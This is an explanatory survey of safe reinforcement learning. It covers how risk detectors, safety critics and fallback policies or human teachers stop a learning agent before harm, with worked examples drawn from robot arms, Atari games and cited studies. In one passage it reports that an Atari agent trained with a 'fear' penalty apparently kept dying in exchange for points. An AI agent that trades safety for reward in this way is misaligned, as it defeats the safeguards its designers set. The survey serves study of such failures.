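# Detecting risk during reinforcement learning and handing over to a safe fallback or a human teacher

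## Why a learning agent needs a way to stop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns a task by acting and observing the results. Whatever it acts on, such as a robot's surroundings or a computer network, is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Nobody tells the agent the correct action, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its answer. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

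What counts is reward over the long run. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, defines the return from step $t$ onwards as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge 1} \gamma^{i-1} r_{t+i}$$

where $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that arrives $i$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away still carries about 37% of its full weight. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Staying above a dense crowd of users earns more now, but flying off to recharge may earn more in the end, and a good learner has to find that out.

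The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The learner normally starts without knowing those probabilities, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. The random action is as likely to be the worst available as the best. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration rules ignore risk.

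In a video game this wastes only time, because the game restarts. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a physical robot arm that pushes an object off a table while learning to move it around. The arm cannot reach the floor, so further practice is useless until a person puts the object back. Somebody therefore has to watch the robot throughout training. If the object is glass and breaks, the person cannot restore it either.

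### Harmful, doomed and irreversible states

Discussions of safe learning often conflate three conditions that call for different responses. The first is present harm. Designers list the states or events that must not occur, and each occurrence is a violation. This is usually the easy case. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has fallen to the ground. For its simulated two-legged Walker, it counts a violation whenever the body's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or the torso tilts too far.

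A state can be harmless now even though a violation will follow whatever anyone does. For example, a robot falling after a stumble it cannot recover from has not yet done anything the designers listed as a violation. Eisele and colleagues add the example of a car on a slope too steep for its engine, which will roll back and crash under any sequence of commands. In the Walker task, the decisive mistake is the push-off, since no correction in mid-air can stop a jump that is already too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such states "irrecoverable" and assumes that the violation arrives within some fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, a planner that looks a few steps ahead could enter an irrecoverable region without detecting the coming violation.

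An irreversible state is one from which the learner cannot get back to useful states by its own actions. Xie and colleagues formalize this by calling a Markov decision process strongly connected if, for any two states, some policy starting in the first has a non-zero chance of reaching the second. Much earlier work on learning without resets assumed this property. The table edge violates this assumption because the states with the object on the floor form a separate component of irreversible states, from which the learner cannot return to the states in which training began.

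Harm and irreversibility can occur separately. A dropped object that the robot cannot pick up may be lying undamaged on a carpet. A warehouse robot that bumps a shelf has committed a violation, but it can back away and carry on. The stumbling robot is bound to fall, but its fall is reversible if it can stand up again.

Whether harm is avoidable also depends on who is in control. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states with no current violation, from the feasible set of a given policy, the states from which that policy will never cause one. Eisele and colleagues instead consider whether any policy could keep the system safe from the current state, with high probability and over a set number of steps. Stopping the learner can help when its own policy would cause a violation but another policy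 could avoid it. For example, a car may approach a bend too fast for the learner's clumsy steering but slowly enough for a competent braking controller. Taking over is a false alarm if the learner would have coped anyway, and it is too late once no controller could cope. A risk detector that waits for visible harm will therefore miss most of the cases in which it could have helped.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

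Although a learner finds out about everything else by trying it, it cannot safely find dangerous states that way, however clever its method of exploration. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a thought experiment called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. Nothing in the starting state indicates which is which.

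*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives an example in which an agent cannot recover from a wrong first action. There are two possible worlds, and the agent acts for $T$ steps. In world 0, choosing action 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing action 1 brings no reward at any step. In world 1, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that knows which world it is in collects a total reward of $T$, but one that doesn't know must make its first choice on the same information in both worlds, so whichever action it picks, there is a world in which it collects zero.

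Choosing the first action at random does not solve the problem. If the agent picks action 1 with probability $p$, its expected total reward is $pT$ in world 1 and $(1-p)T$ in world 0, and at least one of these is no more than $T/2$. In that world, its regret, meaning the shortfall against the best policy, averages at least half a unit per step, however large $T$ is. The agent knows which world it is in after the first step, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge.

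Declining both actions does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent has a third option, known to be harmless, that pays half a unit per step. It can then stay out of hell indefinitely, but it also gives up heaven, and the shortfall is again $T/2$. Plaut and colleagues explain that the agent cannot neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it either, because it might lead to disaster. The agent also needs some source for the knowledge that the third option is harmless.

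Another reply is to lower the standard and ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, which is called asymptotic optimality. An agent in hell meets this standard, since all actions there are equally good, so it is a poor standard where something like a car crash is possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also shows that agents which meet it must in effect try everything, and so end up destroyed or incapacitated where the environment allows it. AIXI, an idealised agent that acts optimally given its prior beliefs, does not meet the standard and may stop exploring.

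The real world is more regular than the puzzle, and this is the best objection to it. One table edge looks much like another, so a learner that has been warned about the first can be careful at the second. Practical methods depend on this similarity. But the learner still needs a first warning and some reason to trust the resemblance, and it can't get either from the untried action itself. Even when Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between similar states, their agent still needs someone to ask.

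So safety during learning requires information from outside the learner's own trials. Plaut and colleagues group the theoretical literature by the source of that information, and the same grouping works for practical designs.

The first source is prior knowledge, which can be a list of forbidden actions, a policy known to be safe, or earlier data. Eisele and colleagues state that safety without any prior knowledge is an ill-defined problem. Their method learns its own safety filter, but it first needs data from 30,000 interactions for a pole balanced on a cart and 4 million for the Walker. Other controllers gathered these data in simulation, without safety constraints. A team working on real hardware without suitable logs would face part of the danger earlier, while collecting the initial data.

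Errors are also recoverable if someone can always reset the system to its starting state, which makes ordinary exploration acceptable. A reset can fix an object dropped on the floor but not a car crash. Plaut and colleagues note that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Resets also take work, often by a person.

The remaining source is a teacher, a person or trusted policy that the learner can consult. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner can find out which action is bad with a single query to a reliable teacher, without trying that action. Queries take up the teacher's attention, but Plaut and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the rate of queries can fall towards zero.

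### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

The idea that a learning agent could ask for help is older than most of this theory. García and Fernández trace programs that learn from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959, and the first "ask for help" algorithm to Clouse in 1997. Their survey divides the field into two main branches, a classification that still holds up.

One branch of methods changes the learner's objective. The learner might maximise its worst-case return, subtract a penalty for variance, or maximise return subject to a limit on some expected cost. The survey repeats an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another of $310 + 2\gamma$. A learner that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, even though its return can be as low as $44 + 2\gamma$. The second policy never returns less than $310 + 2\gamma$, so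 a worst-case learner chooses it, giving up one point of expected return to avoid a possible loss of 266.

That choice is sensible for an agent that already knows the outcomes. A learner that has never seen the object fall has no reason to take the fall into account, whatever its objective. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, similarly criticize methods that treat safety as a soft constraint for implicitly assuming that the agent learns to be safe by experiencing violations.

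Methods on the other branch keep the objective and change how the agent explores, either by using a measure of risk to guide exploration or by bringing in external knowledge. This knowledge may be a good starting point, a set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. García and Fernández classify advice by who starts the exchange, and they call it "ask for help" when the learner does. They explain that the teacher has to stay available because starting knowledge and demonstrations cover only some states, and a learner that explores beyond them is again without guidance on how to act.

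Knowing when to ask for help, the main concern of most later work, was already a problem in Clouse's algorithm. In one version, the learner asked whenever its value estimates for all its actions were close together, which was treated as a sign of indecision. This signal is of little use in a maze, where the true values are close together nearly everywhere because a wrong turn adds only a few steps.

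Both branches continue in work with deep neural networks. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) divide current methods into those that put safety into the learning objective and those that use an external mechanism to modify the agent's actions. They object that the usual form of the first group limits violations only on average. Research on asking for help also continues. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a navigating robot decides at each step whether to keep exploring or ask a human.

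### The loop that every design fills in

Methods that change the exploration by stopping the learner share a common skeleton. Cao and colleagues describe it as three parts: a monitor that scores risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. In its commonest form the rule is a plain either-or:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } \Delta(s_t, a_t) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

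Here $a_t$ is the action the learner proposes in state $s_t$, $\Delta$ is the safety margin the monitor computes, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin the designers accept, and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy. If a human teacher or a reset replaces $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, the same rule describes a request for help. For the arm at the table, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The learner proposes an action, say a quick push to the left.
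2. The risk detector scores the proposal before anything moves.
3. If the score is acceptable, the arm makes the push. If not, control passes to the fallback, which might freeze the arm, draw it back, or call a person. This passing of control is the handover.
4. The system records the state, the proposed action, the executed action, and whether a violation followed.
5. The learner resumes its goal, or drops it.

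A risk score is hard to interpret unless the designers specify who acts next. Goodall and Belardinelli allow a proposed action only if their backup policy, taking over right after it, would keep the probability of a violation below a threshold. This test can allow the agent to push an object recklessly if the backup policy can still catch it, and can reject a gentle push. Many systems compute the risk score with a safety critic, a learned estimator of future violations.

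The handover itself can fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, calls for up-to-date state estimates, an expiry time on each batch of proposed commands, and another fallback in case the system fails to compute a safe action.

Recording both the proposed and the executed action matters because they differ when a safety filter intervenes. Cao and colleagues note that when a filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all appear to lead to the same result, so the learner gets little indication of how to avoid the next intervention.

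Goodall and Belardinelli's filter overrides one action at a time and returns control to the learner as soon as a proposed action passes the check. In Xie and colleagues' system, the learner calls a person, who resets the environment, and practice begins again from a starting state.

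## Defining harm and catching immediate danger

Training or testing a risk detector requires a record of past harm, so designers first turn harm into a number, usually a violation signal $c_t$ that equals 1 if a violation happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) train robot arms by trial and error. In simulation, they read the signal from the simulator's own data, which show exactly when an object topples, collides or leaves the workspace. A real robot has no such data, so they use force limits, keep-out regions and human annotations of failures instead. When their real arm learns to plug in a USB connector, pressing too hard or entering marked regions of the motherboard counts as a violation. In a simulated task where the arm carries a nut to a peg, violations are events that would require someone to step in, such as dropping the nut or jamming it.

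A signal of 0 or 1 gives a scratched table and a broken glass the same value, but finer grades of harm are hard to get right. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, see no reason why scoring harm should be easier than designing a reward, which is notoriously error-prone. People find it easier to recognise an unsafe stretch of behaviour, and Low and Kumar's method needs only that judgement.

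Annotation takes time, though Xie and colleagues found a low-effort way to label irreversible states. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot arms, needs only the outcome of each attempt, so nobody has to mark when things began to go wrong. Every step of a successful attempt gets a risk target of 0. In a failed attempt of $T$ steps, the target at step $t$ is $t/(T-1)$, which rises from 0 to 1. However, a step halfway through a failed attempt gets a target of about 0.5 even if the decisive mistake came at the very end.

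### Harm that depends on history

Some harms cannot be detected from the present state and action alone. For example, a household robot can safely switch on a kettle if it filled the kettle first, but doing so is dangerous if it did not. Its camera shows the same closed kettle in both cases, so the violation signal has to depend on what the robot did earlier.

A finite automaton, which is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, can store that fact. The kettle needs three: empty, filled and violation. Filling the kettle moves the memory from empty to filled, and pouring the water out moves it back. Switching the kettle on while the memory is at empty moves it to violation. Harm then depends only on the pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q$ is the memory state. Once the learner observes this pair, methods that assume harm is visible in the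 present state work again.

Goodall and Belardinelli test this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. One of their rules, which forbids running out of oxygen, being hit, and surfacing without a diver on board, needs five memory states. Another gives the submarine 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver, and it needs just over 30 memory states because the automaton has to count the steps. These memory states multiply the number of situations to learn about. In a grid world with 225 positions, a rule with a ten-step deadline needs 22 memory states, which makes 4,950 combinations. No fixed length of memory is always enough. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves that for every $k \ge 2$ there is a safety problem that a controller can solve by remembering the last $k$ states but not by remembering only the last $k-1$.

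An automaton requires designers who can write the rule down. If they can only point to bad examples, a network can learn what to remember. Low and Kumar use a recurrent network, which condenses everything up to step $t$ into a list of numbers $h_t$, and train it on stretches of behaviour that carry a single label, safe or unsafe. The network gives each step a probability of being safe and multiplies these together:

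$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ safe} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t)$$

A single very unsafe step is enough to make the product small, which fits the idea that one bad stretch makes the whole trajectory unsafe. The policy also needs the memory $h_t$. When Low and Kumar trained a policy without it, the policy could not fully comply with the constraint. Their labelled data, like the initial data of Eisele and colleagues, came from runs without any safety constraint.

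### Fixed rules and background simulation

The simplest detector of immediate risk is a fixed rule, such as stopping when the measured force exceeds a limit. It needs no training data and hardly any computing. Designers can also build some rules into the available actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024), the learner picks a number between −1 and 1 for each joint of a robot arm, and software converts it to an acceleration that keeps the joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). Because the learner cannot exceed these limits, they don't need a detector.

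Rules that consider only the present do little to protect against moving obstacles, since a force sensor registers a collision only after it happens. Kiemel and colleagues test each action in a physics simulation running in the background. Their learner makes ten decisions a second. The simulation runs the proposed action for one step, then a backup policy controls the simulated arm for another $N$ steps. They trained this backup policy beforehand purely to avoid collisions. If the simulation shows no collision, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over and follows the escape route that the simulation found clear one step earlier. The robot avoids collisions as long as the simulation matches reality and the check finds a clear escape route at least once every $N+1$ steps.

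The study has three simulated scenes. In the space scene, a space station and an asteroid orbit the arm on fixed paths. In the ball scene, balls fly at the arm from random directions, one after another. In the human scene, a person reaches for random points and ignores the robot. Without protection, an arm making random movements hit something after about three seconds in every scene. The table gives the average time to a collision when Kiemel and colleagues checked the random movements by simulation. The percentages show computing time as a share of simulated time, so anything above 100% is too slow for real-time use.

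| Look-ahead with the backup policy | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 s (38%) | 3.6 s (27%) | 3.7 s (57%) |
| 0.1 s | 6.8 s (48%) | 10.4 s (42%) | 11.1 s (89%) |
| 0.5 s | 170 s (119%) | 64 s (119%) | 63 s (205%) |
| 2 s | over 2,000 s (235%) | 160 s (239%) | 72 s (474%) |
| 3 s | over 2,000 s (303%) | 116 s (290%) | 65 s (673%) |

A look-ahead of a tenth of a second is too short for the arm to dodge anything. Half a second helps a great deal, but the desktop processor in the study could not simulate that far ahead in real time. Where obstacles move at random, looking further ahead eventually stops helping, because one simulation covers only one possible future and the next real ball comes from somewhere else. When Kiemel and colleagues removed the randomness from the human scene, a two-second look-ahead again gave more than 2,000 seconds without a collision.

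A further difficulty in the ball scene is that no state is permanently safe. In the other two scenes, the backup policy can steer the arm to a region that no moving obstacle reaches, and the arm went more than 40,000 seconds without a collision when this policy was in sole control. In the ball scene, which has no such region, the arm collided after 85 seconds on average. A clear escape route there keeps the arm safe for only a few seconds before it needs another. When braking to a halt was the only backup, the arm collided after 14 to 32 seconds on average across the three scenes, always with a moving obstacle.

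### Replacing the simulation with a learned estimator

Simulating many futures instead of one would deal with the randomness, but it is slow. In a small Pacman maze, a version of Goodall and Belardinelli's filter that samples 10,000 futures ran at about 27 steps a second, compared with 2,600 for a version that looks up a learned estimate.

Kiemel and colleagues train a neural network to predict the outcome of the simulation. They start the simulator in a random state, apply a random action, let the backup policy run for two seconds, and record a 1 if anything collided and a 0 if not. The network learns from many such runs to output the probability of a collision, and the backup policy takes over when the output exceeds a threshold. Computing then takes only 9 to 19% of the time simulated, no matter how long the training runs lasted. However, the network's mistakes become a new source of collisions.

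The network's input affects how early it reacts. A version that scored only the current state tended to intervene too late, when the arm was already in a risky position. The most accurate version scored the next state, calculated from the proposed action and a forecast of the obstacles. When the obstacles can't be forecast, a network that takes the current state and the proposed action is the practical choice.

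With these two better networks as detectors, Kiemel and colleagues trained the arm to reach random target points quickly. The trained arm collided on average every 423 to 1,647 seconds in the space scene, every 96 to 191 seconds in the human scene and every 69 to 89 seconds in the ball scene, depending on the network and the threshold. With more cautious thresholds, the arm reached fewer targets. In the ball scene, when the threshold was set so that the backup policy replaced 30% of actions at the start of training rather than 15%, the trained arm reached about 0.5 targets a second rather than 0.7 and went at most 20 seconds longer between collisions.

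They also trained the arm to drop balls into moving basketball hoops, using only the network that needs no forecast. In this task, the arm went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions in the space and human scenes, and 86 seconds in the ball scene. In the human scene, then, the same kind of detector allowed almost no collisions in this task but one every few minutes in the earlier task. A collision rate depends on the policy as well as the detector, so a team cannot assume that it will hold for a new task. A collision every few minutes would be unacceptable next to a real person. The study's experiment on a real robot used the space scene, with an imaginary station and asteroid.

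An accurate physics simulator may not exist for tasks such as opening drawers or handling soft objects. *Foresight* (2026) describes a detector that instead uses a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's next batch of planned actions. The detector raises an alarm when the resulting failure score passes a threshold. The *ReAP* monitor also scores planned actions before the robot carries them out.

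### Predicting a catastrophe within k steps

An older design needs neither a simulator nor a backup policy and takes little compute, but it learns from catastrophes that the agent has actually experienced. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to fix a fault in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the return of each action. As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data. The network then forgets them, and the agent repeats the mistake. In a toy problem called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learns to stay safe, but with further training it ends up always walking uphill.

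Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model $F$, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the last $k$ states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, with the labels 1 and 0, so it keeps seeing danger states however rare they have become. Its output then lowers the target towards which the Q-network trains:

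$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $Q(s_{t+1}, a')$ is the estimated return of action $a'$ in the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent learns to avoid states that tend to precede a catastrophe. The fear model changes only what the agent learns and never interrupts it, so there is no handover. A team would have to recalibrate $F$ to use it as an alarm, because danger states make up half the training data but far less of ordinary experience, and the raw output therefore tends to overstate the risk.

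The penalty could in principle make the agent too cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of average reward per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.005 for $\lambda = 0.5$. For $\lambda = 40$, the value they used for Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when rewards are at most 1.

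The choice of $k$ strongly affected the results. On the hill, a few steps are enough to turn back, and with $k = 5$ every agent stopped dying within 14 episodes. The same value was unreliable on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it. With $k = 20$, agents with the fear model did far better than agents without it.

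Lipton and colleagues also tested the fear model on three Atari games with $k = 5$, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The model raised the score in all three. It reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as it did without the model. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent was accepting deaths in exchange for points, which is always possible when an agent can offset a penalty with reward.

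Later designs drop some of these restrictions. *ReAP* scores proposed actions as well as states. Safety critics, such as the one in *Recovery RL* (2020), build up their estimate of future violations from one step to the next and need no fixed $k$. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues remove the need for the agent to die first. They show the agent a few short image sequences of dangerous behaviour, and a memory network penalises it when its own recent observations resemble them. This taught the agent to avoid fatal states in a simulated street scene. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders.

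### Missing labels, late alarms and slow harm

All these detectors can miss harms that the violation signal leaves out. With intrinsic fear, if nobody has defined an event as a catastrophe, the states leading up to it go into the safe buffer, and the fear model learns to rate them as safe. A background simulation fails in a similar way when a real object is missing from the simulator. Low and Kumar keep their safety model separate from the rest of the learner, so designers can label some examples of a new kind of harm and retrain only that model, but somebody has to notice the harm first.

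A detector can also be accurate but warn too late to prevent harm. For example, a classifier might correctly recognise a falling pole every time, but only in its last five moves. *PREFAIL* (2026), which deals with robots that carry loose objects at speed, criticises existing failure-prediction benchmarks because they do not mark the point after which intervention is too late. A predictor can therefore score well on them with warnings that nobody could act on. The minimum warning time depends on the fallback. For a car that can only brake, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* says the agent has to look ahead no further than the time it needs to come to a complete stop.

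Slow harm needs a much longer look-ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that fails to resurface. Its oxygen will run out within a known time, but that may be long after the mistake. They suggest lengthening the look-ahead until the filter reaches the desired level of safety, and for the Seaquest rule with a 30-step deadline they used 50 steps. A longer look-ahead takes more time to simulate, and a learned world model becomes less accurate with each step because each prediction is the input to the next. A fear model with a large $k$ labels many harmless states as dangerous only because a catastrophe came later.

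The penalty has to grow as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives the size at which an optimal agent will always prefer a safe action to a doomed one. If the agent receives $-C$ at every step after a violation, and the violation follows at most $H$ steps after the point of no return, it is enough that

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 10 steps requires a penalty of about 0.11, and a delay of 500 steps requires about 151. If designers cannot put any upper limit on the delay, the formula gives them no value for $C$, and they have no basis for choosing $k$ either.

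## Estimating long-term risk

Instead of using a fixed window of $k$ steps, a safety critic works out the risk of an action from the risk of the action that comes after it:

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c$ is the violation signal in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$, and $a'$ is the action it takes in $s'$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything random, including the next state. The risk discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and designers set it separately from the discount for rewards.

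The equation follows from defining the score of an action as the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, counting 0 if no violation ever comes. If the present state is a violation, $N = 0$ and the score is 1, which is the term $c$. Otherwise, $N$ is one more than the number of steps counted from the next state, so the score is $\gamma$ times the average score there. Hao and colleagues use a more general version of this function and prove that its values stay between 0 and 1.

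The factor $(1-c)$ ends the recursion at the first violation. A broken glass stays broken, so without this factor the same accident would add to the score at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total would approach 10. With the factor, the critic measures whether harm will occur, regardless of how often.

In practice the critic is a neural network that learns from single recorded steps. For each step, the training program calculates the right-hand side of the equation, using a slowly updated copy of the network, and adjusts the network's output slightly towards the result. At first only states in violation score high. High scores then spread backwards through the data, first to the actions that lead into those states and then to the actions before those.

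### What discounting hides

With $\gamma = 1$, the score is the probability that a violation ever happens. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the score understate distant harm, because a violation that is certain to happen in $n$ steps scores only $\gamma^n$. For $\gamma = 0.7$, that is 0.70 one step ahead, 0.17 five steps ahead and 0.03 ten steps ahead, so the critic gives a certain violation in ten steps the same score as a 3% chance of an immediate one.

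Designers accept this distortion partly for practical reasons. *Recovery RL* plots critics for several navigation tasks and reports that a larger $\gamma$ made the risk rise earlier and more gradually on the way to an obstacle. When $\gamma$ was too large, high scores spread over the whole map and the critic could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. Designers also keep $\gamma$ below 1 because the equation then has exactly one solution. With $\gamma = 1$, if a robot drives in a harmless circle forever, any score satisfies the equation, which requires only that the risk at each point of the circle equal the risk at the next. Goodall and Belardinelli nevertheless train their backup policy to treat all violations as equally bad, however late they come.

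### Risk under whose future behaviour?

The next action $a'$ has to come from some policy, and the choice of policy can reverse the critic's risk assessment. Suppose an object is on a table, 1, 2 or 3 cells from the edge. The episode ends safely if the object reaches cell 3, and going over the edge is a violation. An arm can push the object one cell towards the edge or pull it one cell back. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the object the other way. There is no discounting, so the scores are probabilities.

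Suppose the learner is untrained and picks its moves by tossing a coin. The object is then equally likely to go either way, and the risks $r_1$ and $r_2$ at cells 1 and 2 satisfy

$$r_1 = 0.5 + 0.5\,r_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.5\,r_1$$

which gives $r_1 = 0.67$ and $r_2 = 0.33$. A fallback that always pulls back has much lower risks. For it, $r_1 = 0.1 + 0.9\,r_2$ and $r_2 = 0.1\,r_1$, so the risks are 0.11 and 0.01.

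Now the object is at cell 2 and the learner proposes a push towards the edge. The push takes the object to cell 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to safety, so the risk of the push is 0.9 times the risk at cell 1.

| Who acts after the push | Risk at cell 1 | Risk at cell 2 | Risk of the push from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner, at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The fallback | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
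| A fallback whose pulls succeed only 60% of the time | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| The learner, with the good fallback replacing any move riskier than 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With a limit of 0.2, a critic that scores the learner's future behaviour blocks the push, while one that scores the fallback's future behaviour allows the same push. The learner-based critic predicts whether the learner will get into trouble if nobody steps in. Early in training it nearly always will, so this critic blocks much of the practice that the learner needs. The fallback-based critic predicts whether the fallback could still rescue the object after the push.

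That second question is usually more useful for a handover, but answering it requires knowing how reliable the fallback is. If the fallback's pulls succeed only 60% of the time, the push carries a risk of 0.47 and the critic should block it. If a team measured its fallback on a dry table and then trained on a wet one, the critic would still estimate the risk at 0.10 and allow the push.

The last row of the table covers the case where the learner gets control back as soon as its proposals are acceptable again. At cell 1 the filter blocks every push, so the object always gets a pull. At cell 2 the learner chooses freely. The risk of the push is then 0.16, because the learner may later bring the object back to the brink. *Recovery RL* uses this mixed behaviour for its critic, which Goodall and Belardinelli criticise as over-cautious. Their own fallback-based score of 0.10 can understate the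 risk, because it describes the whole future only if the fallback keeps control until the object is safe. Small permitted risks can add up to a large one, so Goodall and Belardinelli set limits for the separate steps that sum to no more than the total risk they accept.

Discounting also lowers the scores in the example. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the push scores only 0.12 under the random learner, so even the strictest critic in the table would allow it.

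### SQRL: practising where failure is cheap

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the method that most later safety critics build on. SQRL has two training phases. In pre-training, the agent learns a policy and a safety critic together by practising an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a robot that moves slowly. In fine-tuning, it learns the real task while the critic filters its actions.

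SQRL's filter draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds the limit, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. SQRL has no separate fallback, so it relies on the policy itself to propose a safe action. During pre-training, the agent favours actions just under the limit, because data from the border between safe and unsafe actions improve the critic's risk predictions the most.

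Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks, with a limit of 0.1 and a risk discount of 0.65 or 0.7. With these settings, the filter allows even an action that is certain to lead to a violation, if the violation is more than five or six steps away.

The simplest task, called drunk spider, has a narrow bridge between two lava pits and a long detour around them. Random noise disturbs the agent's movements. SQRL fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts while learning. In the second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and roughly three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no critic. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any of the methods it was compared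 with, but the unprotected learner became better at the task, because SQRL's filter was too cautious to allow the larger movements the new task required.

Raising the limit lets the agent take more risk. With a limit of 0.05, the spider walked all the way around the lava, but with 0.2 it took the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that tuning the limit and the discount factor on the real task is unsafe, so both have to be set in pre-training.

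They also prove that every policy in the fine-tuning phase keeps its discounted risk below the limit, though the experiments do not depend on this proof. The proof requires strong assumptions: the critic must be exact, the pre-training data must cover every situation that comes up later, and every safe state must offer an action that can lead to another safe state. A robot that is already falling breaks the last assumption.

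### Recovery RL: a critic that calls a second policy

*Recovery RL* keeps the critic and adds a fallback. A task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and a recovery policy is trained only to lower the critic's score. When the critic scores the task policy's proposed action above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. This split is meant to avoid making a single policy trade reward against safety within one objective, as most competing methods did.

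Training again has two phases, but the offline phase uses examples of failure instead of a practice task. The team produced these examples deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, where a gripper has to lift a red block from among others without toppling any, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random jitter once it was close. The critic and the recovery policy learned from these data first. In the online phase, the task policy began to learn under their supervision, and all three continued to update. When the recovery policy overrode an action, the task policy's training data listed the action the task policy had proposed.

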